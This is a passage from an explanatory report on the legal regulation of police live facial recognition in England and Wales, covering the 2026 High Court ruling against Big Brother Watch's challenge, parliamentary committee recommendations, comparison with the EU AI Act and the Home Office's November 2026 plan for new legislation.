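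Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, sued the Met. Carlo had been avoiding protests and public events where the police used LFR. They relied on Article 8 and on Articles 10 and 11, which protect freedom of expression and assembly. Both grounds raised the issue of whether the Met's policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions about where, why and against whom officers used LFR. On 21 April 2026, two High Court judges dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*.

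The policy in question dates from 11 September 2024. It allows LFR in only three situations, which it calls use cases:

- at crime hotspots and missing-person hotspots
- in protective security operations, including those at major events and critical national infrastructure
- where specific intelligence indicates that someone the police are looking for is likely to be at a particular place

The argument centred on crime hotspots. Page explains that the Met lays a grid of hexagons over London and scores each one using three years of crime data. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top 25% for the local command unit. Officers also draw on "operational experience". At a hotspot, the watchlist can include only five categories of people, which the policy links to particular types of offence or court order.

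Thompson and Carlo argued that this still let the police deploy LFR across large parts of London, and that "operational experience" was too subjective. The judges replied that even a wide power is not arbitrary if clear rules constrain the people who use it. They took "operational experience" to mean the Met's collective knowledge, based on evidence and used alongside crime data, rather than an officer's hunch. They also found that the police did not choose hotspots by the number of passers-by, since some quiet places qualified and many busy ones did not.

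The judges also gave weight to the other safeguards. The authorising officer must assess whether each deployment is proportionate, taking into account the risk that it will deter people from lawful protest. Together, the rules supplied the "who" and "where" criteria that South Wales Police had lacked. The judges rejected the argument that LFR had become materially more intrusive since Bridges. In a passage quoted by LBC, they said the policy let the claimants foresee the consequences of travelling through an area with LFR "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances".

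The hexagon method partly supports the complaint about scale. Because the Met ranks each hexagon against others in the same command unit, about a quarter of hexagons will always qualify, however little crime the area has. But how much LFR the policy allows is a matter of proportionality, and Thompson and Carlo had not challenged the policy on that ground.

### What the ruling settles

The judgment is good evidence that a force can write lawful rules for LFR without a new Act. To that extent, it supports the Government's 2024 reply and counts against Hamwee's claim that LFR "requires" primary legislation, if she meant that the law requires it. It does not show that the rules were adequate when she wrote, because the court considered only the September 2024 policy, which the Met adopted nearly eight months after her letter and more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. The court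 did not rule on the earlier policy under which they had stopped him.

The 2026 ruling also did not decide whether the police have the power to use LFR, because the claimants accepted that they do. The High Court's 2019 judgment is still the authority on that point. The 2026 ruling concerned only the Met, so another force with vaguer rules could still fail the same test.

The judges did not consider how well LFR works. They refused to admit expert reports on its effectiveness and geographical reach because they thought the reports irrelevant to whether the policy was lawful. They also excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence because it was opinion.

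Page criticises the narrowness of the claim more than the judges' reasoning. Nobody asked the judges to decide whether using LFR was necessary for the offences on the Met's list. The claimants feared that the police would deploy it disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live, but they did not bring a challenge under the equality duty, which Page calls a missed opportunity. The policy says only that authorising officers "should consider" whether a deployment is likely to affect protected groups, and he doubts that this would prevent a discriminatory choice of location.

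He also points to two watchlists of identical size, which the claimants took as a sign that the Met had reused one list at different locations. The judges accepted that this may have happened, but considered it a question about how officers applied the policy, which was outside the case. This is a significant gap because Chiswick had told the peers that the Met creates a new watchlist for each operation, based on intelligence about that place, and much of the argument that LFR is targeted depends on this. If officers do reuse lists, a clear written policy is less of a safeguard than it appears.

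The judges also declined to consider how the policy might apply to fixed cameras, calling this "speculation". Yet the Met had finished its Croydon trial of fixed cameras only the month before. Page argues that the Met will have to amend the policy, which mainly deals with mobile deployments, as it introduces more fixed cameras.

These omissions support Hamwee's advice not to wait for the courts. More than five years passed between the Bridges appeal and the next ruling, according to *AI and Policing*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon. The judges then answered only the question the claimants had put to them. By the time they ruled, the Home Office had already committed to a new legal framework, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted.

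Thompson said after the judgment that he intended to appeal. If he appeals on the same grounds, the Court of Appeal will have to decide whether the Met's rules are clear enough, but it could again leave the common law power unexamined.

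## Watchlists, standards and oversight: what the committee asked for and what followed

Hamwee's letter also made practical recommendations about how the police choose whom to look for, train officers, warn the public and account for their software. Computer Weekly reported that ministers replied to each one by saying either that current oversight was sufficient or that they were already doing what the committee asked. The magazine dates the reply to 8 April 2024, but Parliament lists it under 25 March.

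The committee's broadest request was for a regulatory framework authorised by Parliament. Ministers rejected this in 2024, but on 4 November 2026 a later government announced a specific law, which it intends to include in a Police Reform Bill. The Home Office now calls the existing requirements "a vast patchwork system", much as Chiswick had described them to the peers.

### Watchlists and serious crime

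The committee wanted "specific compulsory statutory criteria" for watchlists, according to Computer Weekly. It asked how ministers defined "serious crime", whether every force used the same definition, and whether someone outside the police should approve watchlists. It had good reason to ask these questions, having heard about the watchlists for Oxford Circus and Silverstone.

Ministers replied that police forces were best placed to decide who went on a watchlist. Computer Weekly reported that ministers pointed to existing safeguards, including reasonable suspicion and approval by a senior officer. Reasonable suspicion cannot protect everyone on a watchlist, because the police also list missing people, whom they do not suspect of anything.

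Under the law announced in 2026, police use of facial recognition must be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. This would not limit the police much in a big city, where someone they want is nearly always nearby. It also does not fit one of the Home Office's own examples, the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching civil orders or notification requirements. They let the other 79 go, so they were apparently checking on known offenders as well as looking for wanted people. The Act will need either a broad definition of "wanted" or more categories.

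Sarah Jones, the policing minister, has suggested a lower limit, saying she would not expect the police to use the technology to find her over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The disputed cases at the hearing were offences such as shoplifting, and nobody there had proposed using the technology for parking fines.

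### Training and public notice

Lord Blunkett asked the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's witnesses who trained the officers. Chiswick said that the Met had seven specialists with extensive training in comparing faces, who went out with the van every time. Just before each deployment, other officers had a briefing on the software's accuracy, data handling and their own unconscious bias. South Wales had 20 trained officers. NEC trained a few people in each force, who then taught their colleagues a version adapted to local policy.

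Blunkett thought this would produce inconsistency as more forces adopted LFR. Chiswick said she ran a national board that shared advice between forces, but he replied that advice "is not the same thing as training". She agreed that a national programme was "a really good idea" and said the police did not have one yet because only two forces had the technology.

That reason no longer applies. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, estimated that about 18 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had used LFR in some form by July 2026. The committee had recommended a national training programme in 2024, but in its November 2026 announcement the Home Office promised a code of practice for all forces and did not mention training. Professor William Webster, the independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wrote in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*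 (2026) that he still saw differences between forces at recent deployments.

Travis told the peers that his force gave public notice of deployments on its website, and that people could see the signs and the big white van. Chiswick admitted that the Met's website was "probably a bit difficult to read". She cited surveys in which 60% to 80% of the public supported police use of the technology, but said that support was lower in some communities. Baroness Sanderson, who lives in Brixton in south London, had raised this problem because stop and search had already damaged trust there.

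Mark Rowe reported in *Peer queries live facial technology* that the committee found the methods of telling the public "insufficient" and asked for a "national, clear and enforceable procedure". One drawback of such a procedure is that wanted people can read notices too. Yeung accepted this, and suggested that after a deployment forces publish the categories on the watchlist, the number of people on it and the reasons for including them. The two forces said they already published figures for every deployment, but these would not help someone decide beforehand whether to take another street. In July 2026 Mahmood promised "broader transparency safeguards" without saying what they would be.

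### Algorithms and the transparency register

Yeung told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that nobody outside NEC had been able to examine the company's training data in the Bridges case. She proposed that an independent agency inspect such systems without publishing what it found about how they worked. Roberts compared NEC's algorithms to KFC's secret blend of herbs and spices. He said the company would be nervous about outside inspection but agreed to discuss it. He had visited NEC's laboratories in Japan so that he could testify in Bridges that the training data was representative. He admitted this was "not quite independent".

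Roberts also argued that people should worry more about what comes out of a model, which laboratories already test publicly, than about what goes into it. This was a good point, since the National Physical Laboratory found the bias in the police's retrospective software by counting the errors it made, without needing to see the training data. But a test covers only the settings and groups that the testers choose, and inspecting the training data could reveal gaps they had not thought to look for.

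The committee recommended independent scrutiny that would protect trade secrets, Biometric Update reported. Edgar's *Facial Recognition Regulation Needed, House of Lords Says* reports that it also wanted the software to have built-in features that explain its results, to reduce human error. In 2024 ministers relied on the independent testing already under way. The 2026 plan would require rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race in any such technology the police use. The plan is closer to Roberts's approach than to Yeung's, since the Home Office did not mention access to training data.

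Lord Filkin asked whether the police had completed the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the public register of algorithmic tools. Travis replied that South Wales met and exceeded the standard's six criteria. Filkin said he did not understand whether that was a yes or a no. After further questions, Travis said, "We have not registered at the moment." The Met had not registered either.

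Hamwee pointed out that ministers had emphasised the register when the committee earlier asked why they did not regulate such systems. Chiswick promised to raise registration with her national board that Thursday and to have it added to the College of Policing's guidance. The committee recommended compulsory registration. According to Computer Weekly, ministers said the Home Office would work with other departments to assess the best approach. They had made registration compulsory for central government in February 2024, but not for councils or police forces. The Home Office's 2026 announcement does not mention the register.

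### Ethics committees and existing overseers

Chiswick listed several bodies that the police could consult, including the Mayor of London's policing office, the ICO, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. She told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that she wanted "a body with teeth" to oversee her, so that she could demonstrate how the Met operated.

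Ethics committees did not have that power. Yeung cited an August 2023 study which found that most forces had one, but with no common structure. Some committees advised on occasional dilemmas, while others were part of a force's internal management. Forces did not have to set one up or follow its advice. South Wales had an internal and an external committee, and published their minutes and any decision not to follow a recommendation. The London Policing Ethics Panel had set five conditions for LFR, and Chiswick said she could not imagine the Met rejecting them. Lord Sandhurst asked both officers whether they would like national guidance, possibly with a statutory basis. Travis said a central source of expertise would help, and Chiswick thought a national data ethics board would be very useful.

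Sanderson suggested that panels of local people scrutinise LFR, as some panels already did for stop and search. Chiswick would not rule this out, and Travis proposed letting residents accompany officers on deployments. Neither officer knew of a formal complaint about LFR in their force. Travis conceded that some people might not complain because they did not trust the police to deal with a complaint.

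The ICO later wrote to the committee that it recognised "benefits in helping to prevent and detect crime" but was "fully aware of the potential harms", according to IAPP's *ICO responds to UK Parliament's facial recognition inquiry*. The Government of the time planned to abolish another overseer, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, through a data protection bill, according to The Record's *British lawmakers question legality of live facial recognition technology*. Tony Eatough, who became commissioner in December 2023, said he would be in post only until the bill took effect in the spring, Rowe reported. The office survived, and ministers now plan to give its functions to a stronger body.

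### From vans to fixed cameras

Filkin asked whether the police could connect many cameras to a very large database and search for suspects across London almost simultaneously. Yeung told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that this was already technically possible wherever there were cameras and a very good internet connection. She said a former biometrics commissioner had likened the change to moving from line fishing to "deep ocean trawling".

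Chiswick thought the idea was impractical. She said that most existing cameras were too high to capture a face at the right angle, and that the police would need an officer close enough to respond to each match. "It simply does not work as a set-up," she told Filkin, who called her answer "very optimistic". Travis added that LFR was a closed system, and that connecting it to a camera network would make the data much harder to protect. The committee sided with Filkin and warned ministers that this possible development was unregulated.

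The Met has since overcome Chiswick's practical objections on a small scale, with the fixed cameras it tested in Croydon and planned for central London. This is still far from the citywide search that Filkin expected to be possible "within a year or so". Chiswick was right that the police need officers on hand to make arrests, but they would not need them just to record where somebody went, which is the use of a network that most worries civil liberties groups. Webster expects facial recognition to become part of existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones.

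The older form of LFR has also spread. When ministers replied to the committee, only four forces had used it, two of them with equipment borrowed from South Wales. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, then promised £55.5 million for facial recognition over four years, according to Biometric Update's *UK government rejects calls for clearer facial recognition laws*. The present government has spent £11 million on tripling the number of LFR vans. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted plans for 40 new vans and asked whether wider use should wait for the new law.

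### The comparison with the European Union

Yeung and Hamwee had both called the UK an outlier among democracies for how fast it was adopting LFR. New Zealand Security Magazine's *UK Lords Committee questions legality of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reported that Hamwee also asked why England and Wales regulated it so differently. The committee mainly compared the UK with the EU, whose negotiators had agreed the AI Act four days before the hearing.

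The Act bans police from using LFR in public places except for these purposes:

- searching for missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding someone suspected of a listed crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, with a maximum sentence of at least four years

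A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Each country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. The ban took effect in February 2025. Biometric Update reported that the EU later provisionally agreed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but those rules are separate from the ban.

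Police in the EU could not have used the Oxford Circus watchlist, because shoplifting is not a crime listed in the EU's AI Act. The Cardiff stadium deployments would have needed outside approval and probably a more specific threat than a large crowd. Hamwee was therefore right about the difference in regulation, although the Act was not yet law when she wrote. The claim about speed is less certain, because Yeung gave no figures for deployments in other democracies, and the only country she discussed where LFR was the norm was China. The plan of November 2026 would narrow but not close the gap in regulation, since the Home Office did not propose that courts approve deployments.

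### The change of policy

The Home Office's consultation ran from December 2025 to 12 February 2026. That month Jones told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the existing rules were "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". Two years earlier, ministers had called them comprehensive. The two descriptions are compatible, but Jones's is hard to reconcile with the requirement that people be able to foresee how the law might affect them.

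The consultation also partly provided the public debate that the committee had wanted the Government to lead. The Home Office received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which it did not treat as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). It also surveyed a representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales and held discussions with under-represented groups (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, 2026). But ministers had already committed to a framework and to expanding LFR, so the public was mainly debating how the police should use LFR, not whether they should.

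On 7 July 2026 Mahmood appeared before the Justice and Home Affairs Committee, now under Lord Foster. According to the committee's transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), she said the Police Reform Bill would codify the framework that had developed through court cases and the police's common law powers. She thought a single expert body would be necessary to oversee it, but had not decided whether the rules should cover shops and other businesses.

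Foster asked Mahmood why this was taking so long, five months after the consultation had closed, and why she had allowed the police to move from vans to fixed cameras without a proper legal basis. Mahmood replied that there was a legal basis and that the courts had found police use of LFR lawful. When Foster reminded her that she had said a new one was needed, she answered that it was for "clarity and consistency of practice across 43 forces". She then conceded that the judgments on current use did not cover future changes in the technology. Her concession comes close to the committee's argument in 2024 that ministers should regulate before the next court case.

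Foster, the committee's chair, followed up in a letter dated 14 July 2026, and Mahmood replied on 19 August.

 The committee published her answer on 2 September, according to its page *Work of the Home Office* (2026).

### The plan of November 2026

The Home Office published its plan on 4 November, attributing the changes to the consultation and not mentioning the committee's 2024 letter. The new law would give specific powers and obligations to the police and other public bodies that use facial recognition and similar technologies. An explicit power would end the police's reliance on the common law.

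A single independent body would take over and expand the work of existing overseers. It would advise on standards, monitor compliance and make recommendations to ministers. In extreme cases it could take enforcement action that might lead a court to ban a force from using the technology. The certification scheme that the committee proposed in 2022 was stricter in one respect, because it would have applied before a force introduced a tool. Ministers would consult the new body and write a code of practice for the police, along with a separate code for businesses that use facial recognition against crime. The separate code settled the question about shops that Mahmood had left open in July, but not how the code would be enforced.

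Webster welcomed the plan as "an important step towards primary legislation". But the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner also wanted to know:

- which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code
- how the law would measure necessity and proportionality
- who would decide whether a particular technology worked and was acceptable
- whether the new body would have enough money and expertise

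His question about the Act and the code matters most for the committee's case, because the committee wanted Parliament to authorise the rules. If the Act requires only that deployments be proportionate, the important decisions about watchlists will still be made outside the Act.

Civil liberties groups want broader limits. The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) argued in its consultation response that the law should cover any tool that identifies, monitors or profiles people for law enforcement, whatever the technology, and should apply to bodies such as councils and the tax authority. TechRadar reported that privacy groups called LFR "an indiscriminate tool". On 20 November Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to a Met trial in which 100 officers carry handheld facial recognition devices, because the devices can scan people's faces without consent. This is not LFR, since an officer chooses whom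 to scan, but it shows why JUSTICE wants a law that isn't tied to one type of camera.

Others worry that rules will hold the police back. Travis had told the peers in 2023 that he wanted "agile guidance" that could keep pace with technology and crime, and that different overseers should not give him conflicting advice. A single body would help prevent that. Ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act, so leaving the detail to a code would help the rules keep pace, but it would also give Parliament less control. The technology industry has not opposed the plan, and Sue Daley of techUK, its trade association, told the Home Office that members supported clear, consistent regulation.

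Mahmood had told the peers to expect the Police Reform Bill before the end of 2026. On 17 November Webster was still waiting for ministers to introduce it. Eight days later the Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including LFR, and invited written evidence until 3 February (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026).
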